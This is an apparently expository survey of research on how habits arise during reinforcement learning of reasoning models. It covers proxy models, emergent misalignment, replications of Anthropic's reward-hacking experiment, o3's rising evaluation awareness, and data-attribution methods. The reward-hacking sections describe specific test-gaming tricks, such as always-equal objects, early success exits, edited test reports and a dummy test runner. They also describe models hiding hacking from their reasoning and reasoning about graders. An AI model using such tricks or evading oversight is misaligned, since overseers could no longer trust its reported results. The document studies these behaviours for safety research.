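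The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. At ordinary rates, the correlation between the small models' ranking and the large model's was below 0.75. When Wang and colleagues made the rate ten to a hundred times smaller, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three small models they tested. At ordinary rates, even a slight increase reversed a single model's ranking of two versions of the same web corpus.

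Their explanation starts from a single training step. If the learning rate is $\eta$, the gradient of the training loss is $g$ and the gradient of the validation loss is $g_v$, the validation loss changes by approximately

$$-\eta\, g_v \cdot g + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g^\top H g,$$

where $H$ describes how the validation loss curves. The first term measures how well the training data push the model in a useful direction. The second can undo some of that progress when the step is large. Suppose dataset A has $g_v \cdot g = 2$ and $g^\top H g = 10$, while dataset B has 1.5 and 2. At $\eta = 0.01$, A lowers the loss by 0.0195 and B by 0.0149. At $\eta = 0.2$, A lowers it by 0.20 and B by 0.26, so the ranking flips. Wang and colleagues found that rankings based on the first term tend to survive a change of model size. They also proved a version of this for random-feature models, a simplified kind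 of network whose training mathematicians can analyze.

A tiny learning rate may not help with reasoning RL, where the model generates the answers it learns from, whereas pretraining text is fixed. A model that barely changes would keep roughly the same pass rates throughout, so the experiment would miss any habit that spreads because early successes make later ones more common. The run would also rarely trigger clipping, which Shao and colleagues suspect of strengthening common habits. Wang and colleagues rank datasets by the best loss each can reach after tuning, but dispositions have no obvious equivalent, since a developer usually tunes for accuracy and gets whatever dispositions come with it. At best, I expect such a run to show which way a disposition first moves.

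A small model's accuracy can also mislead when the model can hardly do the task. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, show that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 was noisy and trended downward during pretraining, while larger models improved steadily on the same data. Their method, rBridge, measures how probable the small model finds each token of a solution written by a much stronger model, rather than grading the small model's own answers. A token with probability $p_i$ contributes $-w_i \log p_i$, where the weight $w_i$ is larger if the stronger model was confident about that token. The weights are meant to make reasoning steps count for more than formatting.

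Using models of under 100 million parameters, rBridge picked the better of two pretraining datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter model 80.8% of the time. It got about 58 of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets wrong. Koh and colleagues had to leave MATH-500 out of this test because it was too noisy at the target size, so they used two easier benchmarks. In another test, a 1-billion-parameter proxy tracked the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, but there they varied the amount of data from one source, not the choice of data.

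Both studies concern pretraining data and how well models perform, so they are only indirect evidence about dispositions after reasoning RL. The idea behind rBridge could still be useful. A small model might never write "I don't know" in a thousand answers, but an experimenter could still measure whether training on new prompts makes that reply more probable. A separate experiment would need to test whether such a change predicts refusals in a larger model.

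### An algorithm ranking that reversed

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) tested rankings of algorithms, not prompts, but at a training stage closer to the one that matters here. Li trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of four sizes on the same grade-school mathematics problems. The algorithms included supervised fine-tuning, which imitates correct solutions, and DPO and SimPO, which learn from pairs of better and worse answers. Unlike SimPO, DPO compares the model with its starting version during training.

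| Accuracy (%) | 1.5B | 3B, all weights | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2 | 10.7 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4 | 18.4 | 18.0 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst of the three methods at 3 billion parameters and below, and the best at 7 billion. It raised accuracy at 1.5 billion parameters, lowered it at 3 billion and raised it again at 7 billion.

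Li trained the 7-billion-parameter models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of extra ones, because the available hardware could not handle full training at that size. To find out whether LoRA had caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both with LoRA and in full. The ranking stayed the same, and no method's accuracy changed by more than 1.6 points. LoRA is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it could still matter at 7 billion parameters. Li calls this a two-by-two factorial, but it lacks full training at 7 billion, the condition that would settle the question.

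Answer format explains much of the reversal. The scores in the table count an answer only if it is in the expected format. Under a more lenient rule for finding the answer, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters is 4.9 points lower and that of supervised fine-tuning is 3.9 points higher, which reduces SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to about 0.6. So SimPO mostly taught the larger model a disposition, the habit of putting its answer in the expected format. However, format doesn't explain why SimPO's deficit at 1.5 billion parameters disappeared in the larger model. At the smaller size, switching scoring rules changed each method's score by less than 1.4 points, so SimPO would have been at least 12 points behind under either rule.

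The 7-billion-parameter results also lack a useful measure of noise, because a software fault gave every run the same order of data whatever its seed, so repeated runs came out identical. Li fixed the fault but repeated runs only at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The study includes no reinforcement learning (RL) above 1.5 billion parameters, so it can't show whether rankings of RL recipes would reverse in the same way.

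### Misalignment in models of different sizes

Several teams have compared emergent misalignment across model sizes. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in all nine of its fine-tuned Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, which had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Even a Llama model with 1 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 9% of the time. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models.

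Part of the disagreement may come from how studies define the effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* required it to appear consistently across seeds, so a model that became misaligned in only some runs would not qualify. The amount of training may also matter. In that paper's experiments, misalignment appeared late, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, and stopping early removed it while keeping 93% of the task performance on average. A study that trained for longer could therefore find misalignment in a model that showed none in a study with less training.

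Both studies found that larger models were more susceptible, though *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes the trend as weak. The training schedule could explain some of that trend. If larger models learn the narrow task sooner, a fixed number of steps gives them more training after that point, which is when misalignment tends to appear. Testing each model at several points in training, and comparing models equally far past convergence, would separate the effect of size from the effect of overtraining.

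These experiments used supervised fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning depends more on the starting model, because the model learns from answers it wrote itself. When they rewarded inaccurate answers, models without safety training became more misaligned than models with it. If they are right, a proxy for reasoning RL has to behave like the target model before training starts, and a smaller model from the same family may not.

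### Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment on open models

A model reward hacks when it passes the checker without solving the problem. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) reported that models that learned to hack their coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) repeated the experiment with models and tools that anyone can inspect.

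They kept the three hacks, which a model could use on any of the coding problems: returning an object that compares as equal to everything, ending the program with a success code before the tests run, or editing the test report to read "passed". They also kept the two ways of introducing the hacks. In one, the prompt included a description of the hacks and an instruction not to use them. In the other, the model first trained on about 70,000 synthetic documents that mentioned the hacks, such as invented news articles and blog posts.

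| Part of the recipe | Anthropic | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Claude | Olmo 3 (7B and 32B), GPT-OSS (20B and 120B) |
| Coding problems | From Anthropic's own production training | Public competition problems |
| Synthetic documents | Several mixtures with ordinary text | Mostly undiluted |
| Supervised training before RL | Coding transcripts from an earlier run | 100,000 general instruction examples |
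| Misalignment tests | Six | Four of the six, with a stricter judge |

Reward hacking carried over well. All four models learned it when the prompt described the hacks, and both Olmo models learned it from the documents alone. Broad misalignment carried over much less reliably. The results below are for Olmo models trained without a penalty for diverging from the starting model.

| Model | Source of the hacks | Average misalignment | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
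|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Prompt | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| 32B | Prompt | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| 7B, seed 1 | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| 7B, seed 2 | Documents | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| 32B, seed 1 | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| 32B, seed 2 | Documents | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Most of the misalignment came from one test, Frame Colleague, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained with the same recipe differed on it by 26 points. The averages also seem to count the two discarded tests as zeros, since they equal the sum of the other four results divided by six. Dividing by four would raise the highest average from 12.8% to 19.3%.

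Golechha and colleagues ran a good control by repeating the reinforcement learning with the hacks disabled. In the document setting, Olmo-32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. Olmo-7B's first seed had the highest score, but the evidence for that model was weaker because its control had also become more misaligned.

These results would be hard to extrapolate to a larger model. With the hacks in the prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model was more misaligned than the 7-billion-parameter one, but with documents it was less misaligned, in both seeds. Either trend could be noise, since only two sizes were tested, with one or two runs of each recipe.

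The replication might also have missed some misalignment. For most runs, Golechha and colleagues tested a checkpoint saved just after hacking had peaked. This would be too early if misalignment appears late in reinforcement learning, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports it does in fine-tuning. They also suspect that some models learned to keep their hacking out of their written reasoning, which could make misalignment harder to detect.

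Some of Anthropic's tests didn't suit smaller models. One required the model to decipher a simple code before it could do anything wrong, and most open models scored 0% because they couldn't read the message. Another counted "I do not have goals" as misaligned. The original judge also wrongly labeled garbled text as scheming. A disposition can seem to rise or fall with model size just because the test measures something else in small models.

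### Behaviors the starting model never shows

Reinforcement learning can reward a behavior only after the model has tried it. If the starting model never does, the rate of that behavior stays at zero, however large the reward. Golechha and colleagues ran into this problem. Without a description of the hacks, the original models never used one before reinforcement learning. After training on the documents, they did, but very rarely.

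A null result from a proxy is weak evidence unless the experimenter knows that the proxy tried the behavior. Suppose a trainer samples 16 answers to each of 64 prompts per step for 100 steps, or 102,400 answers in total. If a small model tries a hack once in 100,000 answers, the expected number of hacks is about one, and there is a 36% chance that none occurs. A larger model that tries it once in 1,000 answers will average about one hack per step. The small model might then finish training without hacking while the large one learns to hack early on, even if both would respond in the same way to a reward for it.

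One solution is a supervised warm-up that makes the behavior more common before reinforcement learning begins. But the warm-up can itself change the model's dispositions. The synthetic documents made Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B significantly more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. If we compared the final Olmo-32B with the original, we would attribute to reward hacking some misalignment that came from the documents. The documents had no clear effect on the two smaller models, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported no such increase in their model.

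The prompt that describes the hacks also forbids them, so a model that earns reward by hacking learns to disobey an instruction as well as to cheat. Either lesson could cause any misalignment that follows. To get the document-trained models to hack, Golechha and colleagues increased exploration by sampling larger groups of answers and loosening the limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become more probable. This confounds comparisons between their document and prompt settings, which differ in exploration as well as in how the model learned about the hacks.

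A two-by-two design could separate the warm-up from the hacking.

| | Hacks disabled during RL | Hacks available during RL |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral documents | Baseline | Effect of available hacks, if the model finds them |
| Documents about hacks | Effect of the documents | Combined effect |

The top right cell is the hardest to interpret. If a model with neutral documents never tries a hack, the cell will look like the baseline even though hacks are available. That would not show that hacking is harmless without the documents. Recording the rate of hacking in all four cells would at least show whether the model had hacked.

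Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, came close to filling that cell. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on varied coding tasks with exploitable checkers, without using documents about hacking. Both models found their first hacks fairly easily, although GPT-OSS-120B was one of the models that had failed to learn hacking in Golechha and colleagues' document setting. Whether a model learns to hack therefore depends on the tasks and training settings as well as the model. Yudelson and Ivanov's tasks offered more kinds of hack, and their curriculum encouraged exploration.

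Yudelson and Ivanov's two models hacked often, including on some new tasks, but showed essentially no broader misalignment. Both scored about zero on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed Monitor Disruption, as it had before the training. Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov added a prompt that condemned reward hacking as a sign of a broken model. The hacking rate dipped and then recovered, and the misalignment scores hardly changed.

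This conflicts less with the UK replication than it may appear to, because both teams found hacking with little or no broad misalignment in GPT-OSS-120B, the only model they both trained. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that the choice of model probably isn't the main explanation for the different results, partly because the UK team, Golechha and colleagues, found some misalignment in GPT-OSS. But the clear increase was in the 20-billion-parameter version. In the 120B version, the UK team found little increase in misalignment when the prompt described the hacks, and a significant decrease when they combined the prompt with the documents.

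Yudelson and Ivanov misaligned both of their models through supervised fine-tuning. An experimenter who used fine-tuning as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning would have wrongly expected reinforcement learning to misalign both too. A proxy can fail because it uses a different training method, even when it is the same size as the target or the same model.

### Tasks with planted shortcuts

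The coding tasks in these experiments are artificial in that the experimenters planted many of the shortcuts. This makes hacking easy to detect and allows a control run in which the shortcuts don't work. Both are much harder with a production dataset, where nobody has a complete list of the flaws.

The drawback is that a planted shortcut may teach something different from a natural one. Golechha and colleagues' three hacks work on every problem, so a model can memorize them. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to prevent this by building tasks with many kinds of test, so that no single hack would pass them all. Both models still found one, which shows that designing the task did not give the experimenters full control over what the models could learn from it. GPT-OSS-120B replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

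The two teams also disagree about what a greater variety of hacks would do. Golechha and colleagues suggest that it would increase misalignment, because a model that can't memorize a few tricks might learn a general tendency to seek reward, which might be connected to other bad behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov consider the opposite possibility, that a model exposed to many hacks learns them as separate tools, while a model exposed to only a few might come to treat hacking as part of its character. Both teams offered these explanations after finding weaker misalignment than Anthropic had.

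Artificial tasks are well suited to testing this. An experimenter could take one set of coding problems, give each problem exactly one working hack, and vary the number of distinct hacks across the set from 3 to 10 to 30. The problems and the share that a model could hack would stay the same. With 30 hacks, the model would get less practice with each, so some runs might not learn to hack at all. The experimenter would therefore need to report hacking rates alongside misalignment. A rise in misalignment with the number of distinct hacks, seen in several starting models, would favor Golechha and colleagues' explanation.

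Fully artificial tasks, such as Wu and colleagues' generated arithmetic and Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, allow even more control. But many dispositions can't occur in such simple settings. For example, a network that only moves around a grid can't say that it doesn't know something.

Artificial tasks are therefore more useful for testing a proposed mechanism than for estimating how large an effect will be elsewhere. For example, they could test the earlier explanation that hard problems might teach a model to check everything because checking helps only when first answers are wrong often enough. An experimenter could give a model arithmetic problems and a checking tool with an error rate that makes it helpful only when the model's success rate is below two thirds, then train separate copies on problems that the model initially gets right 40%, 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. If the explanation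 is correct, tool use should initially rise in the first two cases and fall in the others. This result would show that the mechanism can work. To find out whether it explains self-checking after training on ordinary mathematics, the experimenter would have to measure how often checks there correct wrong answers and spoil right ones.

### A ladder of sizes

A single proxy can't show whether an effect changes with size, so it is better to train several models of increasing size and extrapolate.

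1. Choose at least three sizes from the target's model family, with the same stages of training before reinforcement learning.
2. Measure the disposition in every starting model. If it never appears in 1,000 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, so record how often the model tries it during training too.
3. Decide whether each size gets the same prompts or prompts with the same pass rates, since identical prompts can mean a different effective dose.
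4. Train on the original and the changed prompts at each size, with repeated runs. At the smallest size, also try a second learning rate. If the ranking of the prompt sets flips there, it is unlikely to hold at the target size.
5. Write down the predicted effect on the target, with an interval, before training the target.
6. Train the target on the changed prompts and compare it with a run on the original prompts.

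In an invented example, harder prompts raise self-checking by 4 points at 1 billion parameters, 9 at 4 billion and 14 at 16 billion. Each fourfold increase in size adds 5 points, so a straight line predicts 19 points at 64 billion. Suppose runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each of the two prompt sets gets six runs at each size, for 36 runs in total. Each measured effect has a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/6} \approx 2.9$ points. Extrapolating one step beyond three equally spaced sizes multiplies this by $\sqrt{7/3}$, so the prediction has a standard error of 4.4 points.

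One run on each prompt set at the target size adds noise of $5\sqrt{2} \approx 7.1$ points. The combined standard deviation is about 8.3, so even if the straight line is right, the observed effect could easily be anywhere from 3 to 35 points. A single comparison can therefore detect a reversal or a collapse, but it can't distinguish an effect of 19 points from one of 10. Repeating the target runs would narrow the range.

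Three model sizes are also a weak test of whether the trend is straight. In this example, a bend would be statistically significant only if the middle effect were at least about 7 points from the average of the other two. Adding a fourth size close to the target would help more than extra runs at the smallest sizes.

Li's results show how skipping the final step can lead to a wrong prediction. SimPO trailed supervised fine-tuning by 7.9 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 15.7 at 1.5 billion and 11.5 at 3 billion. A straight line fitted to these gaps against the logarithm of model size predicts a deficit of about 16 points at 7 billion, but SimPO was 9.4 points ahead at that size.

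## Tracing a disposition within a single training run

The largest models usually go through reasoning RL only once. If one of them develops an unexpected habit, its developer is unlikely to train it again on different prompts just to find the cause, and results from smaller stand-ins can be misleading, as Li's reversed ranking was. But the run leaves records, including checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training) and often a log of the model's answers and their rewards. Testing the checkpoints can show when the habit appeared, but it is much harder to find out which answers, and therefore which prompts, produced it.

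### Checkpoints from the training of o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines checkpoints from one stretch of reinforcement learning for the reasoning model o3, which aimed at capabilities and came before any safety or alignment training. The paper studies metagaming, which is reasoning about grading or oversight outside the story of the task. For example, a model that has to fill in a log might reason about whether a hidden evaluation searches its answer for certain keywords. A narrower form is alignment-evaluation awareness, where the model writes that someone seems to be testing its alignment.

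The share of answers with this narrower form of metagaming rose from 2% to 20.6% on a set of alignment evaluations, although this stretch of training included no alignment environments. It stayed at zero on evaluations of hard engineering tasks. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both sets of evaluations.

A model that writes more has more chances to mention a grader, so longer reasoning could have caused the increase. Schoen and Nitishinskaya checked this with Log Falsification, which tests whether a model will falsify records to avoid a penalty. Metagaming rose steadily there while the amount of reasoning stayed roughly constant. Length therefore can't explain the increase on that evaluation, though it may have contributed on others.

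The increase also depended on what was at stake. In one evaluation, the prompt told the model that it was taking a test and that a score above some threshold would block its deployment. With this prompt, the model reasoned about the evaluation much more often as training went on. When the prompt instead said that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, there was no such increase. An experimenter who had used only the second version would have concluded that training had no effect on this disposition.

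These checkpoints establish when the habit grew. They also rule out alignment training as its origin, because the growth came first. They don't show which prompts were responsible, and if the mixture of prompts stayed the same throughout, no number of extra checkpoints could. Let $w_k$ be the share of prompts of kind $k$ and $N$ the number of prompts per step. After $t$ steps the model has trained on

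$$w_k N t$$

prompts of that kind. The totals for code, mathematics and everything else all grow in proportion to $t$, so a habit that tracks one of them tracks the others equally well. Coding tasks with hidden tests may have taught o3 to think about graders. Or every kind of prompt may have contributed a little, because guessing what a grader wants can pay off anywhere. Schoen and Nitishinskaya lean towards the second explanation, but their data fit either.

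Comparing checkpoints would reveal more about which prompts produced a disposition if the prompt mixture changed partway through training and nothing else changed at the same step. Other things often do change during a run. For example, DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's length limit just as "wait" was becoming common in its responses.

### The same prompts for three more weeks

The Olmo 3 family offers an open counterpart to the o3 study. According to their model cards, OLMo-3-32B-Think and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think share a pretrained model and all their later training data, but the newer model had about three more weeks of reasoning RL. Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that it wrote about being under evaluation almost twice as often as the older one. Someone who compared only the finished models might have looked for the cause in a difference between their training prompts.

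*Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measures the habit at ten checkpoints of the newer model's reasoning RL, using eight answers to each of 444 harmful requests from five benchmarks. The rate rose by a factor of about 1.5 on average. It also fluctuated between checkpoints, mostly in the same direction across the benchmarks, so comparing just two checkpoints could have exaggerated the growth or missed it.

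DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training answers for the earlier, supervised stage. In a sample of 6,735 of these answers to safety prompts, 21% already mentioned a possible test, which is a likely source of the habit at that stage. The same check was impossible for reasoning RL because the developers had not released the answers the model generated during that training.

A model's writing may also change without any change in what the model detects. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested Olmo 3 after each stage of training. In the 32B model, the share of answers with any sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.8% before the reasoning stage to 6.1% after it, though their judge rated nearly all of these signs as weak or ambiguous. They also built a linear probe, which reads a single direction in the model's internal activations, to separate benchmark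 questions from real users' messages. This separation was already present in the pretrained model, became sharper after supervised training, and then hardly changed.

Reasoning RL may have made the model more likely to write down a suspicion it already had that it was being tested. But the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would write about being tested, so the probe may be detecting something else, such as the style of benchmark questions.

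Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, metagaming on Log Falsification fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing about them. During training, the model also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, so a keyword count based on an early checkpoint would have missed many of these references.

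### Searching the rewards

If a habit has a recognizable form, a developer can search the logs for answers that contain it and check whether they earned more reward. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a successful search of this kind. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI compared training answers that contained these words with answers to the same task that did not. One reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality scored the answers with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

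Comparing answers to the same task keeps the prompt constant, so a difference in difficulty or subject can't explain the result. For the same reason, the comparison can show that a habit was rewarded but not which kinds of prompt were responsible. To find that out, a developer would have to repeat the comparison for each kind of prompt and see where the habit increased the reward most.

The search shows that the reward favored the habit, but the later fix does not show whether the reward caused it, because OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. OpenAI had found many of these words in GPT-5.5's supervised training data, and it suspects that reusing model-written answers in supervised training helped the habit spread.

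### Comparing gradients

Many habits have no keyword. Gradient-based data attribution tries to do without one by asking whether the update from a training example points in the same direction as an update that would strengthen the habit. Let $f(\theta)$ measure the habit in a model with weights $\theta$. It could be the log-probability of "I don't know" as the reply to an unanswerable problem. Let $u_t(z)$ be the direction in which example $z$ pushes the weights at step $t$, and $\eta_t$ the learning rate. A method called TracIn gives the example the score

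$$I(z) = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)\cdot u_t(z),$$

where the sum covers the steps that used $z$. Each term approximates how much that step's push from $z$ changed $f$.

A toy model with two weights shows how the score favors examples that push the weights a long way. Suppose the habit grows fastest in the direction (1, 2). Example A pushes the weights by (1, 2) and example B by (10, 0). Their dot products with the habit's direction are 5 and 10, so B scores higher because its push is larger, even though most of that push has nothing to do with the habit. Dividing by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 for A and about 0.45 for B. The cosine is better for finding examples that were specifically about the habit, though the dot product better estimates how much each example moved it.

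These scores are approximate even when the training data are fixed. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) compared estimates from a more elaborate method related to TracIn with the true effect of leaving an example out of one update and replaying the rest of training. For supervised training of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects was 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the learning rate. The standard formula assumes a simpler optimizer than developers use, and correcting this raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67. The remaining error was larger with higher learning rates and with more training after the example, so scores are least reliable for the first examples in a long run.

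Gradient scores can still help improve a model. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, used them during PPO training to discard answers whose updates pointed away from human-preferred solutions, and accuracy mostly rose. But a filter can raise accuracy without ranking individual answers correctly, so its success is weak evidence that the scores can explain a habit.

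### When a model writes its own training data

In reasoning RL, an early answer also affects which answers the model generates later. A rare habit that earns reward, such as refusing unanswerable problems, produces more informative groups as it becomes more common. The early successes contribute to what the model learns from those later groups, but TracIn credits them only for their own updates.

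Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by studying one round of PPO at a time. The model generates each round's data before training on it, so the dataset is fixed and a TracIn-style score makes sense. They tested the scores by removing the records that seemed harmful and retraining from the start of the round, which consistently improved performance in their games and control tasks.

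They also followed how a model in a driving simulation learned to slow down when it was close behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, they were mostly records of similar traffic situations. Near the end of learning, the influence scores were mostly noise. The records that appeared to teach the habit therefore depended on the training round, and the last checkpoint would have been a poor choice for identifying them.

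Developers usually want to explain the finished model, but a local score explains only one update. Hu, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so we can't infer from a high score what the final model would have been like without the record.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, start from that missing counterfactual. They define the influence of one use of a training sample as the change in the final model if the trainer had skipped it and then continued, generating new data from the altered model. Running this for every sample would be far too expensive, so they estimate it. Let $\Delta_t^{(j)}$ be the estimated shift in the weights after update $j$ of round $t$. In each later round the shift develops according to

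$$\Delta_t^{(j)} = A_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(j-1)} + B_t^{(j)}\,\Delta_t^{(0)}.$$

The first term carries the shift through the next update, because slightly different weights respond differently even to the same data. The second term accounts for the change in the data, because a model whose weights had shifted by $\Delta_t^{(0)}$ would have generated somewhat different answers in round $t$. Multiplying the final shift by the gradient of $f$ gives the score.

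A sample can look harmful over one round but turn out to be beneficial over several, as some did in a simulated moon landing.

Liu, Tang and colleagues tested their estimates by removing subsets of the data for two simulated robots and retraining with newly generated data. The rank correlations between predicted and actual effects were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Dropping the second term made almost no difference, which suggests that influence through later samples was small.

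We can't yet assume the same for language models. The test covered only two consecutive rounds, so altered data had little time to accumulate, whereas reasoning RL can run for thousands of steps. The mathematical argument for a small effect also assumes a learning rate that shrinks every round. Later samples should matter most for a habit that starts out rare and becomes more frequent each time it is rewarded, and Liu, Tang and colleagues say that the effect need not always be small. They applied the simpler version, without the second term, to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, where filtering by score made training to reduce toxicity more than three times as fast. This experiment again tested how well the scores work for filtering, not how well they explain what a model learned.

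### A planted habit with a known cause

An experimenter can test whether attribution finds the cause of a habit only if that cause is already known. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct the habit of writing the nonsense word "QZXBT" whenever the prompt contained "frobnitz". Nautiyal released the tools for testing attribution methods on this habit as BehaviorTrace.

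The model first imitated ten examples containing the word "QZXBT" for 200 steps, so that it would sometimes produce the word by itself. It was then trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the answers were eligible for a large bonus if they contained the word. The answers that received the bonus are the known cause, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top.

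Nautiyal tested whether those answers caused the habit by removing the boosted answers and retraining the model in a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus was available throughout training. This lowered the rate of the habit by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random left the rate unchanged in all three. Each rate comes from only 20 test prompts, so a 15-point drop is a difference of three prompts, but removing the boosted answers had a larger effect than random removal in every seed. In the first seed, the model still showed the habit 65% of the time after retraining without the boosted answers, largely because of the imitation stage.

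In the main experiment, Nautiyal tested several attribution methods and a control that ranks training steps by gradient size, regardless of the habit. The first two rows below give the share of each method's top-ranked answers that had received the bonus.

| Measure | Value with no information | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking steps, best targeted method | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
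| Ranking steps, gradient size only | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Ranking answers, gradient direction | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Ranking answers, gradient size only | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Alignment of the trigger word's gradient | 0 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

The best targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but the control, which used gradient size alone, did about as well. The bonus created more informative groups, so steps with boosted answers tended to have larger gradients, and any method that separated steps with learning from steps without it would have scored well. When Nautiyal looked only at the early steps in which the model had learned something, every method was close to chance. This part of the failure was unavoidable, because all the answers in a step shared one gradient and no method could have told them apart.

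The next test therefore used a separate gradient for each answer and checked whether a method ranked answers containing "QZXBT" above other answers to the same prompt. The confound was fluency, measured as the average log-probability the model gave the words of its answer. By step 100, between 82% and 93% of answers contained the trigger word, so an answer without it was unusual for this model and got a low probability. Fluency identified the answers with the trigger word at least as well as every gradient method that Nautiyal compared with it on the same answers.

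The third and fourth rows of the table show the scores after correcting for fluency. Gradient size did well in seeds 0 and 2, and direction in seeds 1 and 2. Nautiyal had required in advance that direction clearly beat both chance and gradient size, and no seed met that standard. Generating new answers from the same seed-1 model lowered its direction score from 0.62 to 0.53, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. A conclusion based on one seed and one set of answers would therefore have been unreliable.

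Another reason not to read much into the answer-level scores is that the logs did not include the text of the training answers, so Nautiyal generated new ones from the checkpoint. The model never trained on these, so the test measures whether a method can recognize answers that contain the habit, not whether it can find the answers that caused it.

In all three seeds, the gradient of the trigger word alone pointed partly in the same direction as a target built from places where the model had actually written the word. A target built by putting the word at the start of a reply did not work, and in seed 2 it pointed the opposite way. The signal was clear for words but unstable for whole answers, perhaps because a few relevant words are lost among hundreds of others in a long answer. The result is a reason to develop attribution for short spans of text, but it only compares a word's gradient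 with other gradients for the same word, so it doesn't yet show that such a method would find a cause.

The study, by a single author, covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted habit. It is also an unusual case for attribution, because searching the highly rewarded answers for "QZXBT" would have found nearly all the boosted ones. The task was easier than a real investigation in that the cause was concentrated in the first 200 steps, whereas the cause of self-checking may be spread thinly over a hundred thousand answers. I would want a method to pass this kind of test before trusting its results on a real run.

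### From a score to a retraining test

Attribution scores are best used to choose which prompts to remove in a retraining test. This has worked with fixed training data. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that filtering out the preference data it identified and retraining reduced a harmful behavior by 63%. For reasoning RL, the experimenter would add up the scores of all the answers to each kind of prompt and see which kinds rank notably higher than they would by gradient size alone.

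Retraining can start from a checkpoint partway through the run. Suppose a habit grows from 5% to 20% in the last quarter of a run, and code prompts have the highest scores. The experimenter could restart from the checkpoint just before the rise and train one set of models without those prompts and another without an equally large random selection, replacing the removed prompts in both cases with more of the remaining ones. If the habit reached 12% in the first set and 20% in the second, with a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, detecting the 8-point difference would take about four runs per set. Eight quarter-length runs use as much compute as two full ones, which is still a lot for a very large model but far less than eight full runs.

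High-scoring prompts will often be those that produced many informative groups, so removing them takes away more learning than removing typical prompts would. That could slow the growth of any habit. The random selection should therefore contain as many informative groups as the high-scoring prompts, according to the original run's log.

A branch of this kind can test only the prompts that came after the checkpoint. If earlier prompts had already produced the habit, as the imitation stage did in Nautiyal's model, removing later ones will leave much of it in place.

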